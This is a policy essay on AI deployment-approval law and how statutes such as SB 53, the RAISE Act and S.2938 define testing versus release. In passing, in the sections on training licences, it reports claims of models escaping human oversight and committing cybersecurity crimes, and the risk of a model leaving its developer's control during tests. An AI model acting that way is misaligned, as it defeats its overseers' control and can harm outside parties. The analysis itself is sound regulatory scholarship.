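# Testing without prior permission under AI deployment approval: how the law can separate a test from a release

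## What approval before release means and what comes before it

An approval regime forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Some American legislators now want a similar rule for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A developer could build such a model but could not deploy it (put it to use) until an authority had approved it.

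Officials judge a model on evidence that comes mostly from tests, so somebody has to build and test the model before officials can approve it. A law that requires approval before release therefore needs a testing exemption, which allows this work without prior permission. The exemption is hard to word because a company in a hurry to release a model has a strong incentive to describe the release as a test.

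Approval differs from other kinds of regulation because the model stays unreleased if officials do nothing, whereas under the alternatives the developer may release it.

American states have so far chosen to require disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the severe harms its models might cause and how it will prevent them. These laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which legislators often define by the amount of computation used to train them (for example, more than 10^26 operations). Illinois goes furthest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic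 and International Studies, reports that Illinois requires developers to bring in third-party evaluators, a duty that legislators in California and New York removed from their bills before passing them. Even in Illinois, though, a developer that meets these requirements does not have to wait for the state's approval before releasing a model.

Under liability, the developer releases the model first, and a court may make it pay if harm follows. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The same draft would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under a power to block, unlike an approval requirement, a release is lawful until officials notice the model, assess it and act.

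In voluntary review, a developer chooses to show the government a model. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before public release.

The line between testing and deployment matters under several of these regulatory systems, but it matters most under approval. A company that misjudges the line under a disclosure law may publish a document late, but under an approval law it has released an AI system without permission, which is what the law exists to prevent.

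### The life of a frontier model

To make a frontier model, a developer first runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on an enormous body of text, code and images. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At this stage the model can continue a piece of writing but is a poor assistant. To make it useful, the developer trains it further. People and automated graders score its answers, and the software shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Much of this further training consists of practice on realistic jobs, such as repairing a program or operating a web browser, so the model is already carrying out tasks while the developer is still making it.

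In-house evaluation takes place throughout this process. Staff test intermediate versions for skill and danger, such as the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and report the results to the people running the training.

After that, developers usually give access to outside testers, including specialist firms, academics and government evaluators such as CAISI's. These testers try to make the model misbehave or help with something harmful, which is known as red-teaming. A law that treated any outside access as deployment would apply to this testing too.

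Around the same time, and often earlier, the developer's own staff begin to use the model for their work. An engineer who uses it to write code for next month's product is not testing it in the ordinary sense, although the company will learn something from how it performs. This is internal deployment, whereas external deployment makes a model available to people or organisations outside the developer. Campaigners already use "deployment" in both senses. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

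Developers tend to give selected partners access next. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Partners in such a scheme may report faults to the developer, but they also want to use the model for their own work, such as finding vulnerabilities in their systems before somebody else does. This is real use with real consequences, even though the general public has no access to the model.

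A limited preview opens the model to a chosen or capped group of outside users, which may be a few companies or a very large number of individuals. In a general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. Some developers also publish the weights, and they cannot recall the copies afterward.

Developers continue to change models after general release. They retrain them, connect them to new tools, loosen or tighten their filters, and offer the result under the same or nearly the same name. An authority that approved a model in spring may never have seen the version offered in autumn. Developers can also reduce access, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it switched off two of its models and then gradually brought them back.

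The law could reasonably place the start of deployment at any of several points, which can be months apart. The model probably does its first real work during the period of staff use. The first outsider to use it is likely to be a red-teamer, and the first to rely on it is a partner. Members of the public first get access through a preview or a general release.

Ordinary words like "release" and "launch" don't always refer to the same event, even when they describe a single model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI began on June 26, 2026 with what it called a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, "before releasing more broadly". That wording implies that the release was still to come, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the model was "launching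 today". Under the federal order that President Trump had signed earlier that month, giving a model to trusted partners is itself a release. These differences don't necessarily mean that anyone was trying to mislead.

### American law in December 2026

No American law yet makes a frontier developer wait for permission as a drug company must. The closest federal measure is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which mainly concerns hacking ability. The order directs agencies to build a classified set of tests, which the Director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners",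 and can choose those partners with officials.

So the review comes before the partner stage and well before general release. The administration had cut the window from 90 days, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's client briefing by Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026). Trump had called off a signing in May because he disliked the text he saw. In *Trump signs executive order*, PBS quoted him saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of" the American lead over China.

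Some administration officials had wanted more, and before the May draft they publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press recalled in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But under section 3(c) of the order Trump signed, nothing in the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to how much machinery it set up.

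The events that followed led to a dispute over whether the United States has licensing in practice. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours and restored access gradually after negotiations, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, which it said it had limited at the government's request. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the order called for but declined to publish it.

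The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together create a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step does. The Anthropic episode seems to me weak evidence of this at best, because the models were already on the market, the order covered only foreign nationals, and the worldwide shutdown resulted from a gap in Anthropic's own systems.

It is weak evidence of licensing and is closer to a power to block, borrowed from export law. GPT-5.6 is a better example for the critics. Before the launch, officials asked the company to hold back, and it delayed the wide release until they gave their approval.

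However, OpenAI agreed to a request, and the order contains no penalty for refusing one. Cooper and colleagues, writing before either episode, expected companies to choose when and how to take part. The think tank responds that a request means something different once the government has shown what it can do to a competitor. It says OpenAI certainly took note of how Anthropic was treated. The think tank is inferring OpenAI's motive here, though the inference is reasonable.

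Five Democratic senators pressed the administration on the legal basis for all this. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, they asked which authorities it meant to rely on and whether it would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted their warning that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. In October, after the letter, the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

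An informal system can manage without a definition of testing because officials and the company can agree in conversation who gets the model and when, but a statute has to set this out in writing.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced such a statute, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. That September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them.

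*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, with approval required before a developer can release an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations and could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would remain in force. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would evaluate the models. Because they would have to examine a model before the regulator could approve it, the law's testing exemption has to allow for some outside access that does not count as release.

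Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Its two main rivals would also give a regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block releases. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators do the testing. In an older bill, from September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers go through a federal evaluation programme before anyone used their advanced models in interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). None of these bills is law.

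### A million testers

Suppose Congress requires approval before a model is released but exempts testing, and a company has a finished model that nobody has approved. The company opens it to a million people and labels it a "research preview" on the sign-up page. Users accept that the model may make mistakes and that the company may study their conversations. Every answer has a feedback button under it, and engineers read the feedback and fix some of the faults.

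Meanwhile the million users write contracts and software with the model, take its advice about their health, and in a few cases ask it how to break into a computer. The company tells the regulator that it is still testing and has not deployed anything. If the statute exempts "testing" without defining it, the company has a reasonable argument, and any developer can avoid the approval rule by calling its release a test. A statute that bars all outside use before approval makes the preview clearly illegal, but it also outlaws the work of the dozen red-teamers whose findings the regulator needs to decide on approval.

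## Why testing is allowed without prior permission

A law could close the "research preview" loophole by requiring permission for tests as well as releases. Proposals for approving AI have generally not gone that far. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed that a federal agency approve certain classes of new algorithms before anyone distributed or sold them, and the MONITOR Act also ties approval to release. The usual reasons for exempting earlier work concern evidence, the number of tests, the safety work that testing includes, and the shortage of experts in government. Some of these reasons support only a partial exemption.

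### Approval depends on test results

If a developer needed approval to run a model as well as to release it, and the agency required test results for both, nobody could lawfully collect the results needed for the first approval. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, includes experiments in its definition of approval regulation. The regulator decides "on the basis of experiments performed upon the product".

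The history of drug law shows why products need testing before they are sold. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Companies could hardly produce that evidence unless they were free to test the drug first.

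The circularity argument is sound, but it only rules out demanding the same proof for a test as for a release. An official could still ask easier questions before a test that can be answered without knowing what the model can do, such as whether the building is secure, whether the model can reach the internet and who might get hurt if something went wrong.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the wider analogy with drugs in "An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence" (2024). *Certified Safe* cites them on the difficulty of listing every safety requirement when the risks are new. That difficulty seems to strengthen the case for allowing testing without prior permission. If nobody can list in advance everything a model must not do, nobody can list all the tests that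 would reveal it, and a permit limited to listed tests would exclude the ones most likely to reveal something unexpected.

### Scherer's closed environment

The lawyer Matthew Scherer worked out an early version of a testing exemption for AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Certification would instead change the liability rules, so that a person hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, which applies however careful they had been, and the victim could recover the full amount from any one of them.

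Strict liability would also discourage testing, since every system is uncertified while its developer is still testing it. Scherer therefore proposed that the agency write rules for testing before certification, and that tests following those rules be exempt from strict liability. The developer would have to include the results in its application, along with the source code and a description of every environment where it had tested the system. The agency would then run its own tests.

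The rules would confine testing to "a closed environment". Scherer suggested they might bar tests on networked computers, on robots or other equipment that can handle physical objects, and on machines above a certain computing power. The agency could change the rules with immediate effect and then hold the public comment period and the confirming vote.

Under this scheme a developer doesn't need permission for each test, but it is exempt only while it follows the rules. That structure still looks right, but the suggested conditions are outdated. A ceiling on computing power would exclude the models that approval laws now target. A ban on networked computers would also prevent many useful tests of models that browse the web or attack computer systems, unless the developer built a realistic simulated network.

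Breaking the testing rules also had milder consequences in Scherer's scheme. The developer lost a legal protection and had to pay for any harm. In an approval regime, a developer that goes outside the exemption breaks the law, so the exemption's limits have to be worded more clearly.

### The review queue

Suppose a developer makes 50 versions of a model before finishing it, and the law requires a 30-day review before the developer may test each one. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA takes at most 30 days to review an application to begin a drug trial. The developer needs the results from one version to decide how to make the next, so the reviews must happen one after another. Fifty reviews would take 1,500 days, or just over four years, not counting the tests themselves. By comparison, Salvador says that training a frontier model takes several months.

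The figure of 50 is a modest assumption. Pythia, a set of 16 language models that researchers published for studying how models change during training, includes 154 saved versions of each model. Reviewing every saved version of one model in turn would take 4,620 days, more than twelve years. A developer wouldn't need to test every version, and it could save some time by starting on the next version while it waited, at the risk of wasting the work.

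Grouping the versions changes the sum considerably:

| Arrangement | Reviews | Days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A separate review for each of 50 versions | 50 | 1,500 |
| Batches of ten versions | 5 | 150 |
| One class permit covering all 50 | 1 | 30 |
| One class permit, with three versions falling outside it | 4 | 120 |

Batching requires the developer to describe ten versions before it has made them. That is possible for planned variations, such as the same model trained on different mixtures of data, but much harder for repairs, because the developer doesn't yet know what will break.

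Under a class permit, officials approve a description instead of a version. The description might cover all versions of one model that are trained with no more than a stated amount of computation and tested by the developer's staff on machines with no internet connection. Any version that fits can go ahead. A testing exemption works in much the same way, except that the legislature writes the description and developers don't have to wait. The public loses the chance to have an official look at the particular developer before it starts.

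So the calculation is a strong argument against requiring a permit for every version, but a weak one against requiring a single permit for a whole project. Earlier in the debate, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected to proposals that might give regulators control over "each step of the testing and development process" and warned that requiring "constant permission" would slow innovation. That fairly describes the 1,500-day queue, but a class permit would not require constant permission.

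A legislature could also cap the wait by treating the agency's silence as consent. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. OpenAI included a similar deadline in the federal framework it proposed in June 2026. Government evaluation before release would be mandatory, but the company could release the model if CAISI had not finished in time, and CAISI could not block it in any case. Khan (2026), commenting on that proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a requirement constrains companies only in proportion to the agency's capacity. A deadline for approving tests would shorten the queue mainly by allowing versions to be tested without review.

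### Safety work and scarce experts

Much of the work of making a model safe is testing. *Certified Safe* describes a routine in which staff run small tests very often during training, larger ones less often and the full set on a regular schedule, so that they notice a new ability soon after it appears. Suppose a test shows that version 31 will help a user make a dangerous pathogen. The engineers retrain the model and produce version 32. They can't tell whether the repair worked, or whether it damaged something else, until they test again, and if each version needs a permit first, they have to wait a month to do that.

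An unfinished model that sits on a secure server for a month harms nobody, but delay reduces safety when a company cuts its tests to meet a launch date. Salvador recounts a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressured its safety team to "speed through" testing before a launch. OpenAI needed no permit to test, so freedom to test doesn't guarantee careful testing.

Approval before release removes some of this pressure, because the company cannot launch without the results. A slow permit process for tests would probably bring it back. If developers had to wait a month for permission to run each experiment, they would have a reason to run only the ones the regulator demanded.

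An experiment that tests a model's safety often also helps its developer improve the model. For example, a developer that measures how well its model finds software flaws learns both how dangerous the model is and how to make it better at finding them. A law that exempted safety tests and licensed the others would therefore need some way to decide what each test was for.

The shortage of experts is an older worry. Scherer observed that when a technology is new, the researchers developing it may be the only people able to judge its risks, and that private companies can pay a premium to hire them. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the resulting problem a "technical deficit", meaning that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how AI is regulated.

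Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, takes a similar view of the federal government. Evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and the developers' own talent, and she writes that the government currently has none of these. She slightly understates its access, since CAISI has agreements to test five developers' models before release. Khan also thinks the government could acquire what it lacks.

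She counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each made 50 versions a year, officials would face 250 reviews if every version needed a permit, but only five if each developer needed a single class permit. A shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to require few reviews, but it does not determine when they should happen. Some people would hold one before training begins.

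### A licence to train

Approval at release comes too late to address some risks, because a model has existed for months by the time its developer applies to release it. Somebody could steal it during those months. The weights amount to a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* points out that a thief who copies it is in the same position as a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The model could also get out of its developer's control during a test, or speed up the company's AI research long before any outsider used it.

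ARI and its coalition partners raised incidents of this kind in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. They cited models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes", and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent evaluation of "AI development" as well as of finished models, but did not ask that training require a licence.

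Salvador does propose requiring approval before training, borrowing from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would apply for what he calls a Training Authorization. The application would specify the model's design, training data, timetable and data centres. It would also forecast the model's capabilities at various points in training, with a margin of error for each forecast, and describe safety and security measures suited to those capabilities. A board of officials and independent experts would check the application before training could start.

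During training, the developer would have to test the model at each of those points. If the results fell outside the margins, it would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps tighten security. In an extreme case, such as when the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the board could halt the training. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release and the experiments to show that the model met them. A second approval would follow those experiments.

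Even in this scheme, the developer does not need a separate permit for each checkpoint test. The authorisation covers the whole training run, and testing during the run is compulsory. A licence to train therefore allows a good deal of testing without further permission, and it largely avoids the queue problem because each project needs only one authorisation, at the start.

A board deciding before training also has no model to examine, so it has to rely on forecasts, and part of the circularity returns. Developers can predict a model's general performance fairly well from the computation they plan to use. But the board would most want to know about dangerous abilities that appear suddenly, and Salvador concedes that the available methods do not necessarily detect abilities that emerge this way.

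Security is much easier to inspect in advance, since the data centre and its locks exist before the model does. This makes theft the best reason for a training licence. If the law simply ordered developers to protect their models, without an inspection first, officials might discover a breach only after someone had copied the weights, and nobody could recall them then. However, Salvador also cites RAND research which found that even large investments in security might not stop the best-resourced states. If the regulator insisted on protection against those states, the licence could become a ban on training, so the regulator would have to accept a lower standard.

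A fixed computation threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that a model with 7 billion weights, released in late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold may also cover more applicants, including smaller firms that are least able to handle the paperwork. Salvador accepts that the process could be too burdensome for new entrants and that it must not cause the United States to lose its lead.

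He also accepts that a first version of the law might require approval only before sale, with approval before training added once models become more attractive to thieves. Delaying the training requirement was reasonable in 2024. It is harder to justify now that developers have models like Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws would be useful to any hostile intelligence service.

Recent proposals have mostly moved away from licensing training. OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS, and Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes no power to block a release or a training run. Anthropic's stricter plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests, according to Khan, but this control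 still applies at deployment rather than training.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the earlier stage. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. That could constrain training without requiring a licence for each run. The evaluators would examine a real model, which avoids the weakness of Salvador's forecasts, but someone could steal the model before they finished.

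A lighter option is to monitor development without licensing it. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems are doing AI research themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work nobody had reviewed. Officials would learn more about development before release, but the summary does not mention a power to stop development.

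### Who bears the risk of a test

Drug regulation allows some testing without prior clearance, but not all. A company can study a compound in cells and animals without the clearance the FDA requires for a human trial. Before giving the compound to the first volunteer, the company has to submit an application and allow the agency up to 30 days to review it. The company is looking for evidence in both cases, but the law treats human trials differently because they could hurt someone.

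A legislature that lets AI developers test without permission is therefore making a choice about risk that the circularity argument does not settle. The comparison with laboratory work is reasonable for a model that runs on an isolated machine and is used only by the developer's staff. It becomes less reasonable as outsiders start to rely on the model, or as the model gains access to systems that other people own. A law could require more permission for those tests as the possible harm grows.

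Drug trials also differ from in-house AI testing in who bears the risk. Trial volunteers have agreed to take part and the company knows how many there are, whereas a stolen or escaped model might harm people who never agreed to the risk and whom nobody can count beforehand. In-house testing without prior permission is safe for these people only if the developer's containment works, and under a plain exemption no official has checked that it does.

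## Defining deployment by who gets access

A law that lets developers test AI models without permission must define when testing ends. American drafters have mostly defined this by access, so a developer deploys a model when it lets someone outside the company use it. Between 2024 and 2026 they worded this definition in at least five ways, and the same preview can be a test under one text and a deployment under another. California and New York have enacted their versions. None of the texts requires a developer to wait for official approval, but drafters of a law that does will probably borrow from them.

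### California's two attempts

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to meet certain duties before making a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The same duties would have applied before developers themselves used a model for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance.

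The bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it into use. The developer made that judgement itself. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that the bill would create "a state-sponsored licensing regime".

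The phrase about use was strict. "Using" covered use by the company's own staff, and "exclusively" meant that one other purpose was enough to lose the exemption. An engineer who had an untested model repair the payroll software would have triggered the duties, even if she took notes on how well it did. The evaluation also had to be of "the covered model" itself, so the exemption, read literally, did not cover using the model to grade another model's answers.

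Earlier versions of the bill had two problems that the final wording addressed. According to the committee's summary, the June text required developers to assess a model before "using" it and made no exception for tests, although nobody can assess a model without running it. The ban in that version also covered only commercial and public use. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the bill made "no mention of private or not-for-profit use", which left companies with in-house models unsure whether the bill covered them.

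Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. The codified text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "deploy" as giving a "third party" access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

A company's own use, however heavy, is therefore no longer deployment (SB 53 deals with "extensive" internal use separately). "Exclusively" has also become "primary", so a developer may have other reasons for giving outsiders access, such as winning future customers, as long as evaluation is the main one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shortens the exception to "except developing/evaluating frontier model", which is a fair summary but omits "primary", the word a company would rely on in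 a dispute.

The text also leaves open whose purpose counts. A developer may open a model to users to collect feedback, while the users sign up to get their tax returns done. It is unclear how a court would treat these mixed purposes.

### New York's original and amended texts

The New York State Assembly's *RAISE Act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, used a wider definition. It defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to one or more third parties, with exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. The act also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the definition determined which activities that ban covered.

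This text also covered the developer's own use, but unlike SB 1047, it made an exception for using one model to evaluate another. It had no exception for using one model to train another. On a literal reading, a developer that used this year's model to write practice problems for next year's would have deployed it, and a good deal of ordinary AI research would probably have counted as deployment too. The exceptions also used neither "exclusively" nor "primarily", so a court would have had to decide how to treat access that was partly for evaluation and partly for business.

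"Foreseeably" is harder to interpret. A developer that licenses a model to an app company can foresee that the app's users will get access to it, so those users would count. The word might also have covered a developer that left a model badly protected, although "make available" suggests a deliberate act.

The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449* repealed all this before it took effect and substituted California's definition verbatim. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the aim in its title. The amendment removed the developer's own use from the definition of "deploy", along with the exception for evaluating other models. It also removed the ban on deploying an unreasonably risky model. Elsewhere in the amended act, however, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure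 statement on file. The drafters evidently used "operate" where they wanted to cover running a model in-house.

### Three federal versions

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, defines deployment differently. Under the bill, developers deploy a system when they act to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". This includes publishing an open-source model, and the bill has no exception for testing.

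Under the bill's definition, a developer that let in a dozen outside red-teamers would already have deployed the model. That would be a serious fault in an approval law, but it matters less here because the bill doesn't require the model to pass an evaluation. A developer may deploy once it takes part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hands over whatever officials ask for, so it can enrol first and bring in the red-teamers afterwards. If it deploys without complying, the fine is at least $1 million a day.

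In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which defines development as well as deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition of development: "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". The sponsors needed this definition because their draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

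The definition is useless unless the law separately defines when deployment happens. If the drafters did that the way California does, the two definitions would be circular, because development would be whatever comes before deployment, and deployment would exclude any access given mainly for development. A company running a large preview could call it development because the model was not yet deployed, and say the model was not yet deployed because the preview was part of its development.

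Retraining after release is also a problem, because it is no longer "prior to its deployment" unless each version counts as a new model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says "the line between deployment and development may be harder to draw" for state laws that require changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release. Companies would have a strong reason to argue that deployment starts late, because states could not regulate whatever counted as development.

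Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) returns to California's definition, including "primary purpose", and adds that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce". Those words connect the bill to Congress's power to regulate trade between the states, but they are unlikely to exclude much, since a service available nationwide crosses state lines even if it is free.

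Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Hashim and colleagues, who compare the revision with its two rivals, mention no change to the access test but report that it would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have barred states from adding their own obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Under the revision, a developer might have to apply a federal definition and one or more state definitions to the same preview. This would be a nuisance only if the definitions differed, which could happen as soon as one legislature amended its own.

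### Who counts as a third party

SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act all use the term "third party", and none of them defines it. This would have mattered less under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which also counted the developer's own use, so a model that did the company's accounts was in use no matter who operated it. Once a legislature drops internal use, whether the user is a third party can determine whether the model counts as deployed.

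Customers are plainly third parties, and so are outside evaluators, because the amended RAISE Act refers to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". Evaluators' access falls outside the definition of deployment only because it is for evaluation.

The status of contractors is less clear. Suppose an employee and an agency worker in a developer's finance office both use an unreleased model to prepare invoices. The agency worker is legally an outsider and isn't developing or evaluating anything, so on a literal reading the developer has deployed the model to the agency worker but not to the employee. A court would probably avoid that result by treating people who work under the company's direction as part of it, but the text doesn't provide for this. The Great American AI Act draft is better on this point because acts "directed by" a developer include a contractor's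 work on the model.

Affiliates, meaning companies under common control, matter more because a developer may belong to a group with many thousands of staff. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all define "affiliate", but they use the term to add up a group's revenue and spending when deciding which developers are large. For access, an affiliate probably still counts as a third party, because the drafters had already defined the term and could have written "a third party other than an affiliate". The argument against this reading is that a legislature which counts the group as one business for size should do the same for access.

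The federal definition of an affiliate is a poor model for anyone who wants to add those words. California's definition covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally it misses a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The Act also forbids a developer to hire a third party as auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, which suggests that a company can own part of a developer and still be a third party. SB 1047 had a clause directing courts to disregard corporate formalities, but only when affiliated companies had structured themselves to escape liability.

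A cloud host stores and copies the developer's files on its own machines. While training continues, the exception for developing the model covers this. After training ends, whether this counts as deployment depends on the words "for use, modification, copying". A host that offers the model to its own clients has received it for use, while a host that stores an encrypted file it is not allowed to run has hardly done so.

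Government testers fall under the evaluation exception wherever there is one, but an intelligence agency that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in foreign networks isn't evaluating the model. New York defines a "person" as an individual or one of a list of bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". If a third party has to be a person, an agency can't be a third party, and a developer could supply the model to the government without deploying it. The same argument would be weaker in California because SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "person".

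S.2938 instead draws the line at the developer's custody, which it doesn't define either. If custody means physical possession, a developer that rents its servers has arguably given it up before training ends. If it means control, the developer keeps custody when a contract binds the host. Use by an agency worker on the developer's own machines is within its custody on both readings, and use by a customer is outside it. Use by a subsidiary on its own servers is probably outside too, although an affiliate that "owns" the system counts as a developer in its own right under the bill. Government testing is also outside the developer's custody, but Congress can't have meant to punish developers for allowing it, because the bill requires them to give officials code and weights on request.

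Most people use a frontier model over the internet while its weights stay on servers the developer controls. A company could argue that the system never left its custody and that only the answers did, a reading that would defeat the custody test. The words "otherwise provide access" make this a poor argument, but a drafter could remove it by writing "provide access to any person outside the developer".

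### A free preview for 10,000 people

Suppose a developer opens an unreleased model to 10,000 outside users. They pay nothing, can use it for whatever they like, and agree to fill in a feedback form. The definitions apply to this case as follows.

| Text | Words that decide the case | Is the preview deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "not exclusively related"; "public, or foreseeably public, use" | Yes. Feedback is only one purpose, and 10,000 users look like the public. |
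| SB 53 | "third party"; "primary purpose" | Probably, but the developer can argue that feedback was the main aim. |
| RAISE Act, original | "foreseeably available"; except for "evaluating" | Probably, though the text has no rule for mixed purposes. |
| RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53. |
| S.2938 | "outside the custody of the developer" | Yes. Feedback makes no difference. |
| Great American AI Act draft | "prior to its deployment" | No answer without a separate definition of deployment. |
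| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Same as SB 53, plus "interstate or foreign commerce" | Same as SB 53. |

The texts that share California's wording give the developer the most room to call a release a test. Suppose 10,000 users each send 20 requests a day for 30 days and fill in two forms. The developer receives six million requests and 20,000 forms, or one form for every 300 requests. An official would say that this is a service, because it does people's work 300 times for each form it collects. The developer would reply that it studies all six million requests and that the forms are the smallest part of its data. SB 53 doesn't specify whether to count requests or forms, or to look at the company's plans instead, so neither side is obviously wrong.

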